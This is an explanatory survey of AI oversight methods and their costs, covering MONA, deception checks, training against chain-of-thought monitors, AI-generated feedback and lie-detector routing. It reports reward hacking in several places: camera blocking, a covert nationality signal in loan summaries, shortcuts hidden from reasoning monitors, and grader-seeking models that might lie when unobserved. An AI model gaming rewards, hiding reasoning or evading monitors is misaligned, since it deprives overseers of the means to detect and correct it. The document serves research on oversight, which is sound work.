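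Imperfect foresight can still be useful. In Camera Dropbox, the team added random errors to the approvals and let the agent count rewards over more than one step. The noisier the approval, the more steps the agent needed to count to solve the task. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some number of steps, but when it counted enough steps, it went back to blocking the camera.

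However, extending the horizon doesn't reliably improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The two-step agent takes a bad path that looks attractive because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the loss at the end.

### Letting approval depend on results

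An overseer can also raise the ceiling by finding out what a step leads to before approving it. This brings back the motive to cheat, to a degree that depends on how the overseer finds out. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would expect to finish the task personally | Very safe, but the agent can only take steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
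| How useful the overseer expects the step to be if the agent continues | Allows plans that the overseer can judge but couldn't carry out |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Allows better plans, but a forecaster may foresee that cheating will work and not mention it |
| What happens when the overseer finishes the task | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
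| What happens when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Much like ordinary training, except that tricks the simulator doesn't reproduce earn nothing |
| What happens in the real environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second basis to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. To test approval that depends on results, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used its success as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to the signal. Keeping the copy fixed didn't prevent this, because the agent only needed to learn how the copy reacted.

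In practice, the overseer would usually be a learned model, whose approvals are less accurate than the exact values Farquhar and colleagues could compute for a small grid. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The agent in the best run never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

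That is weak evidence of a permanent loss. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, and Heath mostly ran each setup only once. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't very informative either. Training the second classifier also requires someone who can already recognize cheating, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

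Other work still trains on outcomes but uses step-level feedback to learn from them more efficiently. Ordinary outcome-based training penalizes good decisions made in failed attempts. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use extra information available during training to divide the credit among individual actions. They warn that training directly on such step-level signals can work against the outcome reward. Their method may make long tasks easier to learn, but it doesn't remove the incentive for long-range cheating, because the final result still determines the total credit.

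*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when rewarding each step leads to the same behavior as rewarding the final result. The step rewards must never rank an action that leads to a worse result above one that leads to the best result, and even a tie can let the behavior differ. A score based only on the latest observation can easily violate this condition, because earlier evidence may change which action is best. A MONA overseer should therefore see the whole history of the task, though not its future.

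Meeting that condition would solve the performance problem only where the final measure is trustworthy. If blocking the camera earns the most reward, step rewards that lead to the same behavior will also favor blocking it. An overseer improves safety only when its ranking differs from the flawed measure's.

### How much loss a developer could tolerate

Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that the alignment tax would be very big once AI is capable enough for alignment to really matter. The main reason to expect this is that under MONA the overseer, rather than the agent, has to predict long-term effects. In chip design, for example, a program can measure a finished design's power consumption and area, but judging each design decision in advance takes detailed expert knowledge. A rival could train on the measurements and find designs that no expert would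 have approved along the way.

Long tasks also need many approvals. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a person needs one minute to judge a step or ten minutes to judge the finished work. At a dollar a minute, approving every step costs $50 per task and judging the result costs $10. If a learned overseer let people check only one step in a hundred, their labor would cost an average of 50 cents per task.

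The compute depends heavily on the size of a step. One reader of the MONA post imagined an agent that uses a computer through actions of about ten tokens, with three models debating each action for 10,000 tokens, which would make the compute multiplier m about 1,000. A MONA co-author replied that an agent this weak wouldn't need a debate, and that a step should be larger, perhaps 100 such actions. A step would then have 1,000 tokens, and m would fall to 11 with the same debate. If the overseer wrote only 500 tokens per step, m would be 1.5.

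The same author also expected the overseer's occasional mistakes to do limited harm. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer mistakenly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The author recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, which seemed safe and would prevent many simple errors.

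Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA is competitive today. In early 2025 they advised against using it yet, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating in other ways. They intended it for much more capable systems, which might cheat in ways that overseers no longer notice. They also note that an overseer can put far more effort into approvals during training than would be possible once the agent is in use. It could commission research on the likely effects of a step, or ask the agent to explain its reasons. An overseer with good foresight would give up only those strategies that still look bad after such an investigation.

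Developers may also overestimate what they lose, because they usually compare methods by the same measure they train on. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. The agent looks better than a MONA agent until its programs fail in use, and the company may then treat each failure as a separate bug instead of blaming the training method. The company would have to track failures over the following months to find out which agent is better.

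But a company that doesn't suspect long-range cheating has little reason to pay for MONA. It might prefer to spend the money on monitoring, or to use weaker models for sensitive work. If it turns to MONA only once problems appear, its first attempt will probably perform badly, because giving good approvals takes practice. The algorithm is the easier part. Its developers found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, though in their experiments it was easy to define what the overseer should approve.

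## Checking for deception during training

MONA and the other training methods determine which behavior earns a reward, but not why a model behaves that way. A model may pursue a goal that happens to fit the training tasks, or it may behave well only because it expects developers to change it if it doesn't. Most of the proposals on Hubinger's list therefore include inspecting the model for deception.

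This check can determine whether a proposal is training competitive, because the developer has to retrain any model that fails. Hubinger warns that amplification could be uncompetitive if the models it produces are so hard to understand that they almost never pass.

Simply watching how the model behaves would take too many tests. Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability on every task. Suppose that all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and that the model has behaved well in T tests. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in U later uses is then

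U / (T + U + 1).

To bring this below 1% for a million uses, the developer needs about 99 million tests. At the prices used earlier, these tests cost about $2 million, a hundred times as much as generating a million training answers. A deceptive model is even harder to test, because it may behave differently once it can tell that training is over. Hubinger's checks therefore also rely on transparency tools.

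### Two forms of check

Intermittent oversight alternates between training and inspection. In amplification, it works like this:

1. The model M trains for one phase on answers from a person who consults an earlier copy of M.
2. The person, with the same copy's help, inspects the new M for signs of deception.
3. If M passes, it becomes the person's assistant in the next phase. If it fails, the developer goes back and changes the training.

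The overseer is always at least as capable as the source of the answers M learns from. But M can still become more capable than the overseer by finding a more efficient way to produce those answers, and amplification is practical only if M finds one. Hubinger hopes overseers can check for something simpler than deception, such as whether M chooses its answers by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences.

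Relaxed adversarial training makes the check part of the training objective. In ordinary adversarial training, a second model searches for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and the developer penalizes the misbehavior. Nobody can construct some of the relevant inputs, such as future events in full detail. The relaxed version only requires a description of the situation. The overseer then estimates two probabilities, and their product is the penalty:

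penalty = P(situation arises) × P(M behaves unacceptably in it)

If a situation has a 1% chance of arising and M has a 20% chance of behaving unacceptably in it, the penalty is 0.002. Honest mistakes and useless answers count as acceptable, because the method is competitive only if requiring acceptable behavior doesn't make a hard task much harder.

### What failed runs cost

If each training run passes the check with probability p, independently of the others, the developer needs 1/p runs on average. With p = 0.25, the developer needs four runs on average, which quadruples the average cost of training. The chance that the first four runs all fail is 32%, and the chance that the first eight all fail is 10%. The developer can save time by running several attempts at once, but this doesn't save money.

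The cost increases less if the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later training. If pretraining and later training cost the same, doing the later training four times brings the total cost to 2.5 times that of a single full run.

Checking at intervals saves more, because a failure then costs only one phase. Suppose the developer divides a run into k equal phases, each as likely to fail as any other, and each check costs a share s of a full run. Each phase passes with probability p^(1/k), so the expected cost, in full runs, is

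(1 + k × s) / p^(1/k).

For p = 0.25 and checks that cost 2% of a run each, this gives:

| Phases, each followed by a check | Training alone | Training and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 runs | 4.08 runs |
| 4 | 1.41 runs | 1.53 runs |
| 10 | 1.15 runs | 1.38 runs |
| 20 | 1.07 runs | 1.50 runs |
| 50 | 1.03 runs | 2.06 runs |

With these figures, about ten checks are best. Additional checks would use more resources than they save in retraining. Safety may still require more, since a model that becomes deceptive early in a phase has until the next check to learn to hide its deception.

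The calculation also depends on each check catching any fault from the phase just finished. If a fault goes unnoticed for longer, the developer can search saved copies of the model for the point where the fault began. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests halving the range at each step, which takes about ten inspections for 1,000 copies. The developer then retrains from just before that point, with a change that removes the fault.

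The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that successive runs will probably be almost identical and share the same weaknesses. Suppose a method has an even chance of being good, with a pass rate of 45%, or bad, with a pass rate of 5%. The average pass rate is still 25%, but the expected number of runs is 11 instead of four, because a bad method takes 20 runs on average. After four failures, there is a 90% chance that the method is bad, and the developer should probably change it instead of trying again. The same post recommends using good checks on experimental runs to decide which training ideas to abandon.

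### The price of scoring every update

Relaxed adversarial training needs far more judgments. If one inspection costs 2% as much as a full training run, and the developer repeats it at each of the run's 1,000 updates, the inspections cost as much as 20 full runs. The overseer therefore has to be much cheaper, such as a model that gives a quick estimate.

Suppose the quick estimates add 10% to the cost of training, and the developer still pays for one full inspection at the end. The expected cost is then 1.12/p training runs, where p is the pass rate. To match the ten interval checks in the table, training on the estimates would have to raise the pass rate from 25% to 81%. Raising it to 27% would be enough to beat a single inspection without such training. The pass rate depends on whether training on the check makes models easier or harder to inspect, which Hubinger leaves open.

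The overhead can be smaller in approval-based amplification, where an overseer already scores each answer. Hubinger notes that the same score can cover both the quality of the answer and the risk of catastrophe, so the developer doesn't need separate judgments.

### Passing the check without being safe

Raising the pass rate is worthwhile only if the models that pass are safe. A penalty may instead train a model to avoid whatever the overseer looks for, which Hubinger calls overfitting the oversight signal.

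*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails ends up with an aligned model half the time. The pass rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so getting a model that passes takes 5.6 training runs on average.

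If the developer makes the test part of the training objective, the first run may pass. But if a small change would get a misaligned model through the test, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned, so the chance of an aligned model stays at 10%. On these assumptions, the developer needs 4.6 fewer runs but loses most of the safety that the test could have provided.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that a penalty may also make aligned models more common, especially if it starts before the model can fake good behavior. If the penalty raised their share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better with it, even if every model then passed the test. A company that can afford only one training run can't discard models that fail anyway. Neither post has data on how much a penalty would change that share, and the effect may differ between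 checks.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* uses a simple mathematical model to show that a penalty that removes only the deception it detects can make both aligned models and undetected deception more likely. Suppose that, without the penalty, 20% of models are aligned, 70% are deceptive in a way the monitor catches, and 10% are deceptive in a way it misses. If the penalty eliminates the models the monitor would catch and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, 67% of models are aligned and 33% are deceptive without being caught. Discarding failed runs until one passes gives the same odds but takes 3.3 runs on average. The developer can avoid the higher risk of undetected deception only by being willing to stop after a failed run, which may leave nothing to release.

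### Evidence from written reasoning

The best evidence on training against a check for deception comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model can read this text and look for signs of cheating. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that such a monitor caught far more cheating in programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the model at first became more capable and better behaved. With more training, it continued to cheat but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

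Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

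If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Someone who read only the reasoning would have caught about 89 of those 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the model would have seemed to take fewer shortcuts when it was taking more. A developer who estimated retraining costs from such a check would get a lower estimate at the end because the check missed more shortcuts.

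The damage may also spread beyond the training tasks. *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues) reports that models trained against a monitor can also hide dangerous reasoning on tasks they have not seen.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers can protect a check for deception by never using its results as a reward. They can still discard a model that fails it. Doing this repeatedly somewhat favors deceptive models that pass the check, but much less than training on its results does.

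A check kept out of training doesn't help the model improve, so more runs fail. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has two tests that make independent errors, each as accurate as the first. Suppose also that training on a test makes it useless and does not make the model any safer. The choice is then between these options:

| How the developer uses the tests | Expected runs | Chance that the final model is aligned |
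|---|---|---|
| Trains on both | 1 | 10% |
| Trains on one and keeps the other out | 5.6 | 50% |
| Keeps both out | 11.1 | 90% |

These assumptions about training on a test are pessimistic. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to such training because it can produce the desired behavior, but accepts that it also partly rewards hidden misbehavior. A developer might reasonably train against common faults, such as careless work, and reserve other checks for detecting deception.

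This division works only if training on one check leaves the others intact. In preliminary experiments, *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a model that acts as a monitor can sometimes weaken a deception probe, a detector that reads the network's internal activity. The reverse also happened. If such an effect raised the share of misaligned models that pass the second test from 10% to 30%, the middle row of the table would change to 2.8 runs and a 25% chance of alignment, each half its current value. Developers therefore have to run further experiments to test whether their separate checks still work.

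Developers also have to avoid grading the written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a mistake at OpenAI, where models that scored answers could also see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to measure the effect and found no change in how well monitors could use its reasoning. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

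The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The measurements could still have missed a small effect. If seeing the reasoning changed only 1% of the affected scores, a training run of ten trillion tokens would contain 1.5 billion tokens with an altered reward. The reviewer considered it plausible that this is more than most published experiments on the subject have used in total, so those experiments can't show that this amount is harmless.

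Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its own mistake by building a system that automatically scans training runs for this problem. Such a system should cost far less than repeating a stage of training to find out what the mistake did.

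## Whether AI-generated feedback removes the need for human labor

Most of the schemes described so far are affordable only if models make most of the judgments. Learned judges decide most debates, reward models score most answers, and the overseer in MONA would usually be a model. All of these schemes are designed to keep f, the share of answers that people judge, close to zero. AI feedback has already brought f close to zero for some kinds of preference training, so experience with it is a good guide to how much human labor the more elaborate schemes could save.

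### What human judgments cost

Preference training typically takes at least tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Some of the reward models in the paper's comparison were trained on several hundred thousand labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calculates the price of one simple label. The labeler reads a Reddit post and chooses the better of two summaries, about 304 words in total. Google's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, so a label cost $0.67. At that price, 300,000 labels would cost about $200,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on compute.

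Expert labels cost far more. Almost anyone can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but only a specialist can tell which of two legal arguments is sound. As models master the easier tasks, more of the answers still worth judging need a specialist. These answers take longer to judge (a higher h), and specialists earn more (a higher w). At ten minutes per judgment and a dollar a minute, as in earlier examples, each judgment costs $10, and 300,000 cost $3 million.

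Spending on such work has grown quickly. Mercor supplies AI companies with lawyers, doctors and other specialists who grade answers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September. In the first half of 2026 it took in $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a competitor, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

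Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). At $60 an hour, the contractors' share for the first half of 2026 would pay for 6.8 million hours of work, or about 6,800 people working full time for six months. Some of this work is testing models rather than labeling training data.

Expert labor is still a smaller expense than compute. The figures imply that Mercor earned about $360 million from all its customers in 2025, less than a tenth of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic alone spent on research and development compute that year. But Mercor is only one of several suppliers, and money may not be the only constraint. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in the company's network, but only a few could judge, say, a new proof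 in topology. Foody also argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in this being true, though his company's revenue supports the claim so far.

### How AI feedback works

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version, Constitutional AI, to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. It has two stages, the first based on rewriting answers (steps 1 to 3) and the second on comparing them (steps 4 to 6):

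1. The developer takes a model trained only to be helpful and gives it a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The model answers, criticizes its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions.
4. This new model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
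5. A reward model learns from these choices.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 against the reward model.

About ten written principles replaced all the human labels for harmfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on such labels, partly because crowdworkers in an earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught that project's assistant to be evasive. With written principles, the developers could instead ask for a model that explains its objections. They could also change the goal without collecting new human labels.

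People still did a good deal of the work. They supplied the labels for helpfulness, which went into the same reward model. Crowdworkers wrote many of the harmful requests by trying to bait a model, and they compared the finished assistants. The researchers chose the principles in a way they called "fairly ad hoc".

### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues at Google set out to compare AI labels with human ones on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Lee's team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with labels from either people or a much larger version of the model. The larger model compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because the position of an answer tends to affect which one a model chooses.

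| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers that people rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and people tend to like longer answers. Correcting for length lowered the figures for summaries to 61% and 59%, which are still about equal.

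Each AI label cost about 6 cents, less than a tenth of the price of a human one. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a similar price, about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by GPT-4. Compute has since become cheaper. At the $2 per million tokens used in earlier examples, a label for one of these Reddit summaries would cost less than half a cent. Comparing two answers of 10,000 tokens each, in both orders, would cost 8 cents, while an expert who needed ten minutes would cost $10.

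A developer training its strongest model has no larger model to do the labeling. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a labeler the same size as the model being trained, and people still preferred the resulting summaries to the original model's 68% of the time.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness). The finished models were equally good, though, so a developer can't judge labels by the reward model's accuracy alone. Label quality still mattered. A better prompt raised the AI labeler's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people then preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time.

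These tasks were easy for ordinary people to judge, and the price comparison leaves out experts' wages. The study therefore shows that AI feedback can replace the cheapest human labels, which are not the main expense for the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

### AI feedback in 2026

AI feedback has become a routine part of training. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use models' verdicts to train reward models, filter synthetic training data and compare models. The written principles have also changed. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Writing such a document takes more thought than choosing ten principles, but the work does not grow with the number of answers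 judged.

Developers still use human labels in this process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends trying AI feedback first but predicts that larger operations will eventually add human feedback. Some developers send difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. As a rule of thumb, the book describes human data as noisy but with little bias, unlike AI feedback.

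This difference matters because more labels reduce noise but not bias. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of nine people is right 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. A model that is always wrong about the same 10% of questions stays at 90%, however often the developer asks it. People can share biases too, as Recchia and colleagues found when freelancers researched GPT-4's answers, so adding more people does not always improve accuracy this much.

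### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

To correct an AI judge's bias, a developer needs some labels that are known to be right. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding any number of the judge's labels improves the evaluation at most as much as doubling the number of labels known to be right.

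The proof applies under these conditions:

- Every answer gets a yes-or-no score, such as correct or incorrect.
- People provide correct scores for a random sample of answers, and the judge scores as many more as the developer likes.
- The developer wants an estimate of the model's average score with no systematic error, and doesn't know beforehand how the judge errs on this model.
- The judge's scores are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

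The basic method is to take the judge's average score on a large set of answers and add a correction. The correction is the average difference between the human and AI scores on the answers that both have scored. For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with a judge that scores the answers like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct answers | 810 | 90 |
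| 100 wrong answers | 20 | 80 |

The AI judge is right 89% of the time, but it accepts only 830 of 1,000 answers, so it puts the model's accuracy at 83% instead of 90%. If people score a sample of the answers, the developer can measure this seven-point error and correct for it. The remaining uncertainty depends on the size of that sample, because a million more AI scores would measure the judge's acceptance rate more precisely but wouldn't show how often the judge is wrong.

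With unlimited AI scores, each human label becomes worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. In this example ρ² is 0.31, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,450. In other words, about 690 people's judgments give the same precision that 1,000 would give without the AI judge.

In a more favorable case, the judge might reject all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. It then makes as many mistakes as the model, so it only just meets the condition, and each human label is worth 1.8. Even then, only half of the rejected answers are wrong, and people have to find out which.

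The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. In a more general version of the result, a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth of the model's errors could reduce it by a factor of up to 20. Judges may be this much better where checking is much easier than answering, or where there is enough data to train a specialized judge. In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, though, Dorner and colleagues usually found reductions well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no scores, the reduction on exam questions exceeded two only when leading models judged a far weaker one.

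Developers can also try to save labels by using what they already know about a judge's error rates, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes. In the table above, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A developer who knew both rates could recover the model's true accuracy without any new human labels:

(0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90.

But if the first rate could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the result could range from 97% to 84%. Estimating the rate more precisely again requires human labels, and the rate may be different for the next model.

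### From evaluation to training

The theorem doesn't directly limit how many human labels AI feedback can replace in training, because training doesn't require an unbiased estimate of the model's average score. Training can work as long as better answers usually get higher rewards, and some mistakes in individual judgments cancel out. Lee and colleagues replaced all the human labels for a task, a reduction of far more than a factor of two, even with a labeler no larger than the model being trained.

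But a developer also has to test whether the training worked, and the theorem applies fully to that test. Suppose one version of a model scores 90% and the next scores 91%, on separate sets of questions. For that difference to be statistically significant, people have to judge about 6,600 answers from each version. At $10 per judgment, that costs $66,000 per version. An AI judge no better than the model could reduce the cost to $33,000 at best.

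Dorner and colleagues also show that a weak judge can rank better models below worse ones, which is more worrying for training. Suppose the judge answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 800 right and 50 more, and model B gets the same 800 right and 100 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, although B is the better model. Each time a model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, its score falls, so a model that copied all 200 mistakes would get the highest reward.

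This is an extreme case, since a judge that reads an argument may recognize a good answer it could not have given. In the Google DeepMind debate experiment, a smaller judge improved a larger model even without a critic, until the model learned to exploit the judge. Human labels are useful for noticing when this happens, even if they make up a tiny part of the training data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the textbook, describes new work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees of recovering what people prefer. This could reduce human labor considerably, but human labels are still needed to correct the bias.

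### Mistakes that judge and model share

The danger is greatest when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model and the judge each get 10% of questions wrong on a multiple-choice exam with four options. If their errors are independent, the judge will choose the same wrong option as the model on about 3 of every 100 questions the model gets wrong. If they learned from similar data and share 60% of their errors, the judge will approve 60 of those 100 wrong answers, and training will reinforce them. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so measuring it doesn't reveal the problem.

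Dorner and colleagues cite several studies in which models rated their own answers more favorably than other models' answers. Model judges also tended to prefer long answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality. Developers can correct for a bias once they know about it, but listing every bias in advance seems infeasible.

Open-ended professional work is hard for AI judges to evaluate. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts assess models' advice on executive decisions and concluded that human evaluation was the best method for such tasks. The one AI judge it tried had the biases found in earlier studies. But the paper acknowledges that human evaluation is hard to repeat, because the same experts may not be available when the next model comes out.

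### Models that learn to please their grader

A model may also learn what its grader wants and pursue that instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this tendency, called reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They had to separate a wish to please the grader from a wish to please the user or the developer, which usually lead to the same behavior. Their method was to put the two in conflict:

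1. They wrote artificial news articles, papers and textbooks according to which the grader rewards one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy used that style 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the leadership instead.

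The team applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training. For conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept this promise far more in a late version than in an early one. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to earn a reward, and then lie when it thinks nobody is grading.

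To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat, which fits its trainers' impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

This is evidence against relying on any grader, human or AI. In one version of the documents, the graders were automatic checkers of the kind used in outcome-based training, but a model could just as well learn what human raters like, so hiring more people to give rewards would not solve the problem. Human judgments that don't affect the reward, such as audits of the model during training, would be more useful.

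### Sending only suspicious answers to people

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that people don't have to label everything and can instead write the principles, check random samples, and review the cases that models flag as difficult or suspicious.

People can detect common errors in AI verdicts cheaply by checking a random sample. If they examine 300 random verdicts and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At $10 each, the checks cost $3,000, whether the model has made ten thousand verdicts or ten million. But showing that errors are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks and $300,000, so to find rare errors, people need to know which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

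*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, tested using a lie detector to choose which answers go to a trusted labeler. The detector uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. Suspicious answers go to the trusted labeler, which is expensive, and the rest go to a cheap one that a plausible lie may fool. A reward model is then trained on all the labels. The detector's output doesn't enter the reward directly, which weakens the training incentive for the model to evade it.

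The method worked better for larger models. With a detector set to flag 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Even 14% is high for a detector that missed only 1% of deceptive answers in the training data, so the detector probably became less reliable once the model had been trained.

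The savings depend on how many honest answers the detector flags by mistake. When the team trained the detector on the same kind of data as the model and set it to catch 90% of deceptive answers, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other data did much worse.

Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers are deceptive and a trusted labeler charges $10 per answer. Having the labeler check them all would cost $1 million.

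| Model and detector | Honest answers flagged | Answers sent to the trusted labeler | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, matching data | 0.3% | 4,785 | $48,000 |
| Llama, other data | 3.7–14% | 8,015–17,800 | $80,000–$178,000 |
| Qwen, matching data | 1.9% | 6,305 | $63,000 |
| Qwen, other data | 43–67% | 45,350–68,150 | $454,000–$682,000 |

In every row, 500 deceptive answers still go to the cheap labeler. Selective review reduces the labor by about 95% with a good detector, but may reduce it by only a third with a poor one.

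The team also tried automatically giving flagged answers a negative reward instead of sending them for human review. When false alarms were rare, this worked about as well and required no trusted labelers during training. People still had to label the examples used to train the detector.

Several things limit these results. A reader could always identify the lies from the conversation, so a model that read the text would have caught them more easily. The study did not include reasoning models or outcome-based training. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), an earlier study of the method, found that it reduces deception only under certain conditions, including a detector that misses few lies and a strong penalty for moving far from the original model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that detectors based on internal activity became much less accurate on models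 specifically trained to lie, which are the models for which a developer would most need selective review.

### Which human work disappears, moves or remains

Developers are ceasing to pay people for routine comparisons that any careful reader could make. Models make them for a small fraction of the price, and on harmlessness they did better than the crowdworkers. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any biased labeler, including badly instructed crowdworkers, so cheap labels are not worth keeping just because people made them.

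Much of the remaining human labor is moving to work that developers can reuse, such as writing principles, labeling examples for a detector or building environments where agents can practice. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. One expert can replace thousands of separate judgments by designing a realistic task with an automatic check.

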